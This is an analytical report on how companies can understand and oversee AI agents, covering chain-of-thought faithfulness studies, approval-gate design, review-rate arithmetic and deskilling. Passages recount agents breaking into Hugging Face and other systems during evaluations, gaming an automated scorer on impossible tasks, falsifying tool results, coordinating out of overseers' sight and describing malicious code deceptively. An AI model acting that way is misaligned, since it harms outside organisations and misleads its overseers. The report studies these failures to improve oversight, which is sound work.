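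In the best-known hint experiments, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models with six kinds of hint in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that acknowledged it, so a long, careful-looking explanation was not a sign of reliability. When training led a model to exploit hints more often, the model acknowledged doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

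Those models are now old. Young (2026) summarises Anthropic's results in *Lie to Me* and repeats the test on 12 open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. The hints changed 10,276 answers, or about 29% of those given with a hint. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged 39.7% of its changes, the lowest share, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged 89.9%, the highest. A model's family and training predicted how often it acknowledged changes better than its size did.

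A company therefore cannot assume that a result for one model applies to another, or to the next version of the same product. How often the reasoning acknowledges an influence also depends on the kind of influence. Across all 12 models, the reasoning acknowledged only 53.9% of changes caused by hints that invited the model to agree with someone. A manager whose agent handles access requests would most want to see this kind of influence in the reasoning.

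Young also found, using a keyword search, that about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they have recognised. A simpler possible explanation is that a final answer is short and leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, if Aldermoor stores only the sentence that the agent writes in the ticket, an auditor will miss most of the acknowledgements in the chain of thought.

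These percentages are less exact than they look. In earlier work, Young classified the reasoning in the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The test also uses exam questions with planted hints, and nobody knows how closely its rates would match those for access requests. When Cornish and Rogers, whom Young cites, gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles, it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A model might likewise acknowledge a suspicious instruction in a ticket more readily than an ordinary note that settled the decision.

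More capable models may not be easier to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This finding was based largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection.

According to Young, Baker and colleagues argue that a model's stated reasoning can help people detect dangerous behaviour even if it does not match the model's internal process exactly. A supervisor who wants to know whether an agent is about to do something forbidden only needs text that tends to reveal it. Explaining a particular refusal to the employee it affected requires more, because the text has to be right about that case.

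### What METR learned about the Hugging Face attack

The largest public attempt to establish why agents acted followed a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's own agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack began during internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards, so it arose in testing rather than in an ordinary business workflow.

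METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

Each agent had to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software, and an automated scorer would decide whether it had succeeded. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They broke into Hugging Face and searched for private data. METR concluded that they did this mainly to find out how the scorer worked, although their actions alone might suggest that they wanted to steal the answers.

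METR judged the agents' motives from their stated reasoning. It had AI agents analyse the transcripts, or full records, of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In their reasoning, 97 mentioned getting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. When the analysis assigned each agent one main motive, about 60% were after the scorer and about 30% after solutions or transcripts. METR notes that these motives were often hard to separate and that it did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

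The reasoning also revealed a mistake that investigators could hardly have guessed from the agents' actions. The agents had already worked out how to produce the required answers, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained the wrong way, so they did not simply submit them. They spent part of their effort getting around this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never built.

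Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but METR found that such doubts rarely limited what they did. This supports Baker and colleagues' argument. Anyone reading the reasoning at the time would have had a clear warning, whether or not it fully explained the agents' motives.

#### Access, time and limits

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits, instead of the two days originally planned. They received about 1,300 transcripts with unedited chains of thought, along with the contents of the main message board, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

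Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that METR did not notice for some time, such as missing a large amount of data for a draft chart and reporting nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent had written a harmless-sounding description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the analysing agent did not clearly report this as deception. A second analysing agent, asked to re-examine the case, suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

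A company that has one agent explain another's decisions may still not learn why the first agent acted. The second agent may only restate the first agent's justification in more polished form, even though it has the complete record and no stake in the outcome.

The transcripts were slightly incomplete, and about 7% contained tool results that agents had falsified. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious experiments, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

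The investigators could not rerun cases on the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented a test that might have settled the motive. METR could have told the model that the scorer would never read its transcript, then checked whether it still took an interest in Hugging Face. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

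OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. It also admits that some of its judgement calls were influenced by a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The criticism of the terms is fair, but outsiders would know much less about the agents' motives without the transcripts OpenAI provided.

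### Beliefs in Anthropic's transcripts

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. These cases also arose in testing, but the explanation was different. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, they could in fact reach the real internet.

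The three models reasoned differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's system, and continued. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be wrong if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that the environment was staged, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. An internal test model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

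Anthropic sees the incidents as more an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, largely because the models were wrong about where they were. That interpretation depends on the models having acted on the belief they stated. The Mythos 5 transcript could also have come from a model that was set on completing its task and wrote whatever let it continue. Accurate instructions would have prevented the breach if the model was acting on its stated belief, but a model set on finishing the task might have found another excuse.

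Anthropic could help separate the two by rerunning the case with a prompt stating that the internet was real and outside systems were off limits, then comparing how often the model continued. Anthropic says that a prompt disclosing the internet access might have changed Claude's behaviour.

Unlike most companies, OpenAI and Anthropic develop their own models and had saved the full chains of thought. Aldermoor buys its agent from a vendor, which may show customers only a summary of the reasoning and may replace the model before anyone asks about a decision.

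### How long it took to notice

In two of these cases, investigation could not begin for months because nobody had noticed the agent's decision. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, on 18 June (19 June in Australia). It had been researching public medical spending, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI says this too happened during an evaluation and that it found no evidence of access to patient records.

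| | Medicare portal | Anthropic's three cases |
|---|---|---|
| First access | 18 June | April, for the earliest |
| The AI company found out | By 12 August | 24 July |
| It notified those affected | 10 September | 27 July, reaching two of the three |
| Time until discovery | Up to 55 days | 85 to 114 days for the earliest |
| Time from discovery to notification | At least 29 days | 3 days |

The date of 12 August comes from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) also reports that OpenAI learned of the access in August. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* puts the total delay at 84 days. OpenAI then sent its warning to an inbox for tips from the public, where government staff first saw it almost 36 hours later.

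Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed its models either.

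Anthropic took longer to discover its earliest case. The evidence had been in its records since the spring, but it had not searched them for such incidents. It began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. OpenAI's search is much bigger. Information Age reports that the company is spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents.

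The attack on Hugging Face came to light within days, though not through OpenAI's monitoring. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it asked for some credentials to be cancelled and found that they already had been. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article, citing the company's technical report, says the behaviour behind the attack first appeared in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

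A similar delay at Aldermoor would make a wrong decision much harder to explain. In 84 days, its agent would decide about 3,600 more requests on its own and could rewrite its notes. Without a saved copy of the March note, the IT manager could not have run the test that explained Priya's refusal.

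## Human approval and review of agent decisions

Priya could have had her folder a week earlier if an employee who knew the audit was over had looked at the agent's refusal that day. Many companies have people review some or all of what an agent does. How much this helps depends on which decisions the reviewers see, whether the agent then does exactly what they approved, and how often they notice mistakes.

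### Four ways to review decisions

Under the strictest form of human oversight, the agent prepares each change and waits for a person to approve it. Under approval by risk class, the agent waits only before the kinds of action the company considers dangerous. With sampling, the agent acts at once and an employee later checks a random selection of its decisions. A company can also have another model check the decisions and send people only the ones it flags.

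| Form of review | What it would mean at Aldermoor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | An employee confirms every access decision, about 400 a week | The agent waits, and busy reviewers hurry |
| Approval by risk class | Managers confirm only requests for payroll, finance and customer data | A request that the agent puts in the wrong class never reaches a manager |
| Sampling afterwards | An employee checks 20 random decisions every Friday | Mistakes take effect before anyone looks |
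| Review by another model | A second agent checks every decision | Both models may make the same mistake |

An approval gate applies only when an agent tries to make a change, so it does not catch a wrong decision to change nothing. A rule that a person must confirm every grant would not have helped Priya, because the agent left her access as it was. An approval gate would also miss a ticket that the agent wrongly put at the bottom of the queue. Aldermoor would find these mistakes only if its reviewers also looked at refusals and low-priority tickets.

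Reviewing a sample of the agent's decisions after it has acted suits mistakes that the company can easily undo. If the agent gives a designer access to the wrong folder on Monday, an employee who reviews the decision on Friday can remove the access, and no harm is done if the designer never opened the folder. Sampling is a poor safeguard for payments and permanent deletions, because the money or data may be gone by Friday.

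### What an approval covers

In another invented case, Aldermoor's finance manager approves an agent's $4,000 payment to a supplier. Three things can still go wrong. The agent could alter the payment, for instance by following a malicious instruction in an invoice to send it to a different account. Two copies of the agent could use the same approval at the same moment and pay twice. Or the bank's reply could get lost, so the agent cannot tell whether the payment went through and sends it again.

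He and Yu (2026), in *KedgeFlow*, describe the same three failures in data centres. In one of their examples, an agent has approval to take a test server out of service and tries to use it on a production database. Their design ties each approval to one exact action and lets the agent use it once. Applied to the payment, it would work like this:

1. The agent submits a proposal that names the action, the account and the amount. The system freezes these details.
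2. A separate program checks the proposal against company policy and the available evidence, which can include the manager's approval. If the proposal passes, the program issues a signed permission, called a grant, for that proposal and no other.
3. The agent sends the grant and its request to a gateway. Only the gateway holds credentials for the payment system, so the agent cannot pay anyone directly.
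4. The gateway compares the request with the grant. If the account, the amount or the identity of the caller differs, or the grant has expired, the gateway refuses.
5. The gateway marks the grant as used in a record that all gateways share. It checks and marks the grant in one indivisible step, so only one of two simultaneous requests can succeed.
6. The gateway confirms that company policy has not changed in the meantime, sends the payment and records the result. If no reply arrives, it records the outcome as unknown, and the grant stays used.

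The grant also identifies the exact resource, not just its name. If someone deletes a folder and creates a new one with the same name, an approval for the old folder does not cover the new one. A grant can also carry a condition, such as requiring that nobody has changed the folder's settings since the approval. The check is fully reliable only if the system that makes the change performs it in the same step. If the gateway checks the condition a moment earlier, another change can happen in between.

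#### What the tests covered

He and Yu work at OpenKedge, which publishes KedgeFlow's code, so they were testing their own design. All 58 of their tests passed. In the largest test, up to 128 programs at a time tried to use the same grants, making 6,560 attempts on 82 grants, and exactly 82 attempts succeeded. When 32 identical requests reached the gateway together, it carried out one and refused the other 31. In another test, the target made the change but returned an error, and the gateway refused the agent's second try.

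Twelve of the scenarios simulated an agent under an attacker's control. The system refused requests with an altered target or details, and it did not accept a claim of approval that the attacker had hidden in a tool's output. Three attempts to reach the target without going through the gateway also failed.

These tests support the claim that the gateway enforces a grant correctly, at least on a small scale. He and Yu ran the tests on one computer, with a simulated target and a scripted program in place of a language model. They did not test crashes, real business systems, or whether a company could find and close every route around the gateway, such as a forgotten API key.

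KedgeFlow also has drawbacks. The gateway must refuse all new actions when the shared record is unavailable. If a reply is lost and nobody can determine from the target system what happened, the outcome may stay unknown indefinitely, and someone at Aldermoor would have to phone the bank.

#### Good enforcement of a bad approval

In one scenario, He and Yu deliberately made the policy too permissive. The agent requested a harmful action, received a valid grant and carried it out. The gateway worked as intended, but like any permission check it cannot catch a wrong choice that the rules allow.

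Approvals that are sensible individually can also be harmful together. In an example from He and Yu, a service runs on three servers and needs two of them. One agent has approval to shut down the first server, and another has approval for the second. Both grants are valid, but the service fails if the agents use them at the same time. KedgeFlow also doesn't recognise two grants for the same purchase as duplicates, so an agent could still buy the item twice.

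A manager may also approve something different from what she read. Suppose the agent's summary on her screen describes access to regional payroll totals, but the frozen proposal names the group that can see individual salaries. If she approves, the gateway will grant access to individual salaries. The approval screen should therefore take its text from the frozen proposal, not from the agent's summary.

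### How many mistakes get past reviewers

A simple formula gives the number of wrong actions that reviewers fail to catch:

```
Errors that pass = actions × error rate × (1 − share reviewed × detection rate)
```

The detection rate is the share of wrong actions that reviewers recognise as wrong when they check them. In an invented example, a large company's agents take 10,000 actions a week, and 1% of them, or 100, are wrong. Reviewers check a random 5% of the actions and recognise 60% of the errors they see.

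```
10,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.60)  =  100 × 0.97  =  97
```

Of the 100 errors, 97 pass. The table shows what more review would achieve if each check took two minutes.

| Review | Hours a week | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 17 | 3 | 97 |
| Random 50% | 167 | 30 | 70 |
| Every action | 333 | 60 | 40 |
| Every action, by two people who work independently | 667 | 84 | 16 |

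Reviewing every action would take more than eight full-time employees, who would still miss 40 errors a week. In each of the first three rows, reviewers spend about five and a half hours for every error they catch. The company can reduce that time only by choosing better which actions to review or by raising the detection rate.

#### Choosing by risk

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 actions involve sensitive systems, and 20 of the 100 errors are among them. If the company spends its 17 hours reviewing only the sensitive actions, reviewers catch 12 errors, four times as many as with a random sample. Eight sensitive errors go undetected, compared with about 19 under random sampling.

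Reviewing only sensitive actions depends on sorting the actions correctly. If an agent makes 20 errors in sensitive actions and labels five of those actions as ordinary, no reviewer sees those five. If reviewers catch nine of the other 15, 11 errors pass. An agent is also more likely to mislabel an action it has misunderstood, so review may miss the errors that most need it.

#### Choosing with another model

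Now suppose a second model checks all 10,000 actions. It flags 60 of the 100 wrong ones and mistakenly flags 5% of the 9,900 correct ones. People would have 555 flagged actions to review, which takes about 18 hours. If they recognise 60% of the flagged errors, they catch 36, which is 12 times as many as with a random sample, for almost the same work.

Having a second model flag actions for human review helps less if that model tends to miss the same errors as the first, as the manager agent in Anthropic's shop did. If it flags only 20 of 100 wrong actions and reviewers catch 12 of those, 88 go through. Reviewers could not detect this problem from the flagged cases, which exclude the errors both models miss. The company would also have to sample unflagged actions.

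#### What a random sample is good for

Reviewing a 5% sample prevents few errors, but it lets the company estimate roughly how often its agents are wrong. The estimate will be too low unless the company corrects for the errors that reviewers miss. In this example, reviewers find three errors in a week's sample of 500 actions, or 0.6%, when the true rate is 1%. The estimate is also imprecise. If the error rate doubled, reviewers would find six errors a week on average, but even at the original rate they would find six or more about once every twelve weeks by chance. The company needs several weeks of results to distinguish a real increase in errors from chance.

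A company can measure the detection rate by slipping some deliberately wrong requests into the reviewers' work and counting how many they notice. Without such a test, the rate in the formula is a guess. If the company guesses 90% when the true rate is 60%, it will expect 10 of every 100 errors to pass when everything is reviewed, but 40 will.

### Why reviewers miss mistakes

The formula treats the detection rate as fixed, but it probably falls as agents improve. A professor of management information systems at Drexel University, summarised by Inc. Russia, argues that an AI system may work reliably for months, so employees get used to their checks rarely changing the result. When the system does fail, their employer expects them to step in and take responsibility for the error.

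Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. People may overlook a problem because the system did not point it out, or follow the system's recommendation even when other information contradicts it. For example, a manager might approve an employee's payroll access because the agent recommends it, even though the employee's supervisor has told her that the employee is changing jobs. People who supervise office agents probably miss errors in these ways too, but the research covers automation in general and does not show how many they miss.

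A conscientious reviewer may also become lenient because errors are rare. When 1% of actions are wrong, someone who approves everything without reading it is right 99% of the time. If reviewers instead read all of 10,000 actions, recognise 60 of the 100 errors and mistakenly reject only 2% of the correct actions, they reject 60 wrong actions and 198 correct ones. More than three quarters of their rejections are mistakes, so complaints will push them towards leniency, just as complaints would push the IT manager when she adjusts the agent's instructions.

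A reviewer can also miss a mistake simply because nothing on the screen reveals it. An employee who spent two careful minutes on the designer's ticket would still have approved it, because the agent had named the campaign folder there. Training the employee to be more suspicious would not help much, but displaying the group's name from the company directory would help.

### How experienced users supervise Claude Code

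Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without asking more often than new users do. Users can approve the agent's actions one at a time or approve them all automatically. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its models, including Claude Code sessions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions.

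Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that people begin by checking each step before it happens, which gives them little reason to interrupt, but with experience they let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong.

That explanation fits both figures, but they don't show that supervision stays equally good. The study measures how often people step in, and a user who interrupts 9% of steps may still miss most of the bad ones. Users stepped in to correct the agent or add missing technical information in only 32% of cases, and in 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would leave the most trusting users in the experienced group.

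Human oversight was also less common for complex tasks. Among customers who connect their own software to Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls for simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, involved some form of human oversight. For complex tasks, such as finding unknown security flaws, the figure was 67%. A complex task can involve many steps, so confirming each one takes more work.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and it did so more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on the simplest ones. In 35% of these pauses it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Such pauses help when the model detects its own uncertainty. They would not have helped Priya, because the agent's reasoning showed no doubt about refusing her.

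Almost half of the agent activity in Anthropic's data was software development, where programmers can test the code and restore an earlier version. If an agent sends an employee the wrong salary file, however, the company cannot undo the disclosure. People who supervise agents with access to personnel or payment systems may therefore be less able to let an agent proceed and correct its mistakes later.

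### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

Anthropic is an example of what happens to employees' attention when agents do a large share of the work. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people in August of that year. In October 2026 its research institute published *How Employment is Changing at Anthropic*, which covers the whole company. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic*, the researchers were Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic; Nathan Wilmers of the MIT Sloan School of Management; and Regina Catipon, a data scientist at the software company Atlassian. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that they used employment records, data on AI use, measures of output, staff surveys and interviews with 17 employees.

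#### More output for each employee to check

In March 2026, Anthropic's agents together worked more hours than its employees for the first time. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that this total included agents working autonomously. The better-known August ratio of six agent hours to every human hour counts only interactive agents directed by an employee. Financial Express reports that the ratio was 19 to one in the research departments.

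Output per employee rose between December 2025 and May 2026. If employees still checked every item themselves and spent the same total time checking, they would have much less time for each one.

| Work | Output per employee, compared with before | Time available per item |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes submitted by engineers | 5.1 times | 20% of the earlier time |
| Contracts processed by legal staff | 3.1 times | 32% |
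| Invoices processed by accounts payable | 1.4 times | 71% |

The last column is a calculation, not a finding of the study. Engineers may now spend less time writing code and more time checking it, which would leave more time per item than the table suggests. They may also split their work into smaller changes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

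To check whether quality had suffered, the researchers compared how much AI-written and human-written code engineers later deleted, removed because of bugs or reversed, and found no significant difference. This is reassuring about errors that someone noticed, but the counts exclude errors that every reviewer missed. If people check AI-written code less closely, it could look as good as human code while containing more undetected faults.

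The study also compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not. The adopters' code output rose sharply, but the researchers caution that engineers who chose the tools may already have been more productive or had larger projects.

#### Agents waiting for people

In interactive Claude sessions, the agent spends about 80% of the time waiting for a person. Researchers conclude that human attention now limits how much the agents can produce. The share of time spent waiting can rise because agents get faster, even if people respond as quickly as before. If an agent takes ten minutes to finish a step and the employee takes ten minutes to respond, the agent waits half the time. If a newer model finishes the step in two and a half minutes and the employee still takes ten, the agent waits 80% of the time.

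The 80% figure may include time when a session sat idle because its user was in a meeting or at lunch, so it doesn't measure how much of the day employees spend reviewing. But it suggests that if a company requires approval for every action, it will lose much of the speed it bought the agent for, and its employees will feel pressure to approve actions faster.

Employees have also started building systems to manage their agents. The share of interactive sessions devoted to this "meta-work" rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Infobae reports that in an April staff survey, 20% of employees said their work had changed from doing tasks to managing Claudes. The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that part of the increase comes from the company's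 growth, but meeting time also rose by 16% among technical employees who don't manage people.

#### How long it would take to read everything

Press accounts disagree about how long it would take employees to read all the text their agents produce. Financial Express reports 424 hours a week for engineering and research, 43 for finance and accounting, and 35 for sales. For non-technical employees, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports about half the working week, or some 20 hours, while Infobae reports more than half a working day a week, or a little over four hours.

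These three versions cannot all be right, and a week has only 168 hours, so one person could not work 424. A decimal point may have gone missing, since figures of 42.4, 4.3 and 3.5 hours would come close to Infobae's version, though not to Quiroz-Gutierrez's. This is a guess, and none of the three versions of the figures for non-technical employees is a reliable basis for planning staffing. The practical conclusion for engineers holds either way, because even 42 hours of reading would fill a working week.

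#### Fewer junior employees

The share of junior employees in Anthropic's technical departments fell from 21% in early 2025 to 14%, and their share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. The company tripled in size within a year and hired more technical staff in absolute terms, so NDTV rightly describes this as a falling share and not a hiring freeze. But unless total technical hiring at least tripled, the number of new junior technical hires also fell.

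AI is probably part of the cause. In the April survey, about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they were hiring less because of AI. Hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, which people need to direct and check agents. But a company that hires few beginners may later have fewer people who have learned to judge the work.

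Anthropic makes the agents it studied, employs two of the four researchers, and published the results while preparing to go public. The study does include findings unfavorable to the company, such as the idle agents and the decline in junior hiring. The researchers warn that much of what Anthropic does would not carry over to the wider economy. Its employees know the models unusually well, so supervision elsewhere may well be worse.

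### Reviewing everything or choosing what to review

Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every agent action. According to The Decoder, it argues that such rules slow work down without necessarily making it safer, and that companies and policymakers should invest in monitoring agents after deployment. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells agents whose value depends on working without interruption. Still, the example with 10,000 actions partly supports it, since approving every action takes 333 hours a week and reviewers miss 40 errors even if they stay equally alert throughout.

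Universal approval also shifts blame from managers to reviewers. Suppose nine employees share those 10,000 reviews. Each checks about 1,100 actions a week, of which 11 are wrong, and misses four or five of the errors. The audit trail then names an employee as the approver of each of the 40 missed errors. The company can show that it had human oversight, which some laws require, while the employees take the blame for failures that their workload made nearly certain. Without reviewers, managers would at least have to answer for the agent's errors themselves.

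Requiring people to approve every action has the advantage that nobody has to decide in advance which actions matter. Selective review leaves that decision to whoever writes the risk classes and to the model that sorts requests into them. The person who writes the classes may be under pressure to keep the reviewed group small. An outsider can easily verify that a company reviews every action, but has to understand the business to judge whether a company that reviews only 5% of actions has chosen the right ones.

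I think selective review is still the better choice for most companies, provided the categories do not depend only on the agent's own interpretation of a request. At Aldermoor, the access system could send any request involving the payroll group to a manager, however the agent classified it. There are 80 requests a week for payroll, finance and customer data. Even at ten minutes each, reviewing them would take managers about 13 hours a week in total, and ten minutes is long enough to look up the group and call the employee's supervisor.

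A 5% sample of the 300 requests that Aldermoor's agent decides alone each week would be too small. If 1% of decisions are wrong and reviewers recognise 60% of the errors they see, checking 15 decisions a week would catch about five of the year's 156 errors. Checking all 300 after the agent has acted would catch about 94 and take ten hours a week. The agent would not have to wait for a reviewer, and the checks would include its refusals.

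## How staff lose the knowledge to understand or take over a process

An employee who reviews an agent's decisions has to know what a correct decision would have been. Aldermoor's five service-desk employees know this because they used to handle access requests themselves. If they came to recognise only 30% of the agent's errors instead of 60%, checking all 300 weekly decisions would take just as long but catch about 47 errors a year instead of 94. They would also find it harder to handle requests by hand if the agent stopped working.

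### Skills, newcomers and reasons

Deskilling happens when people lose the ability to do or judge a task because a machine now does it. People hired after the machine took over may never gain that ability. A company can also reach a point where nobody knows why a process works the way it does.

An invented example shows how all of this can happen to a single rule. For years, Aldermoor's service desk refused to let suppliers' engineers open a folder of calibration data, because a contract with one customer forbids it. The staff knew the reason, but nobody wrote it into the access policy. Two years after the agent takes over, one of the staff no longer remembers which suppliers the contract covers. A colleague who joined last year has seen only the tickets the agent passes on, so he has never heard of the contract. Once the staff who knew the reason have left, the agent may keep refusing access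 because its notes include a summary of old tickets, but nobody can tell whether Aldermoor could safely change the rule.

When nobody remembers why part of a process is done a certain way, staff can't recover the reason through practice or learn it from an experienced colleague, as they could with a skill. Someone at Aldermoor would first have to suspect that there was a reason, then work it out from old contracts and emails.

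### Taking over from a machine

Engineers met this problem in factories long before language models existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described how automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operators rather than remove them. The usual approach left operators responsible for abnormal conditions, and Bainbridge argued that a more advanced control system may make their contribution more crucial. Because operators mostly watch while the machine runs the process in normal conditions, they have to take control when it fails using skills they have had little reason to practice.

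At Aldermoor, the IT security employee who handles unusual requests no longer sees the ordinary ones that would show what is normal. Employees who once did the job by hand can draw on years of ordinary requests, but their successors lack that experience. In its first few years, an agent therefore depends on experience that new staff no longer gain, even though it may seem to need little human knowledge.

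In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) measured how quickly people made decisions when they had to take over a navigation task from a failed expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a problem. Slower decisions were associated with low situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought it most likely happened because people had switched from actively working through information to passively receiving it.

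Staff can lose track of a situation without losing the skill to handle it. A service-desk employee who could easily decide an access request might still need a whole morning to take over from Aldermoor's agent. Training would not shorten that time much, because she would have to find out which requests the agent had half finished, which approvals it was waiting for and which old instructions it was still following.

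*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a 1999 paper, explores ways of dividing a control task between a person and a computer, since intermediate levels of automation might keep the operator involved. An approval gate, where an agent prepares an action and a person approves it, resembles these intermediate levels. It may preserve less awareness than a company expects, because an employee who only approves actions still receives information passively and sees every case without working any of them out.

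The navigation results apply best to work that cannot wait. If Aldermoor's agent fails, most employees can manage without a new folder for a few hours while the service desk catches up. The same delay would immediately affect operations at a company whose agents schedule deliveries or control production.

### What people learn when AI does the work

The best recent evidence on newcomers comes from programming. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. The participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, using instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution on request. All 52 then took a quiz without AI.

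The programmers with the assistant averaged 50% and those without it 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap is substantial by either figure, at about three quarters of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average.

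The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding faults in code, the skill people most need to check AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because programmers without the assistant learned from their mistakes. The median programmer in that group ran into three errors and had to resolve them alone, while the median programmer with the assistant ran into one.

Results varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns.

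| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for faults | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
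| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn. Still, the table suggests that people can learn while using AI, though the task takes a few minutes longer.

Other trials also suggest that the effect on learning depends on how people use AI, though their overall results conflict. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises several. In a trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised later test scores without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Participants who had used it to explain concepts gained most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help improved immediate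 performance but lowered later performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was mostly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Fan and colleagues found that AI help improved people's essays but made no detectable difference to what the 117 participants learned.

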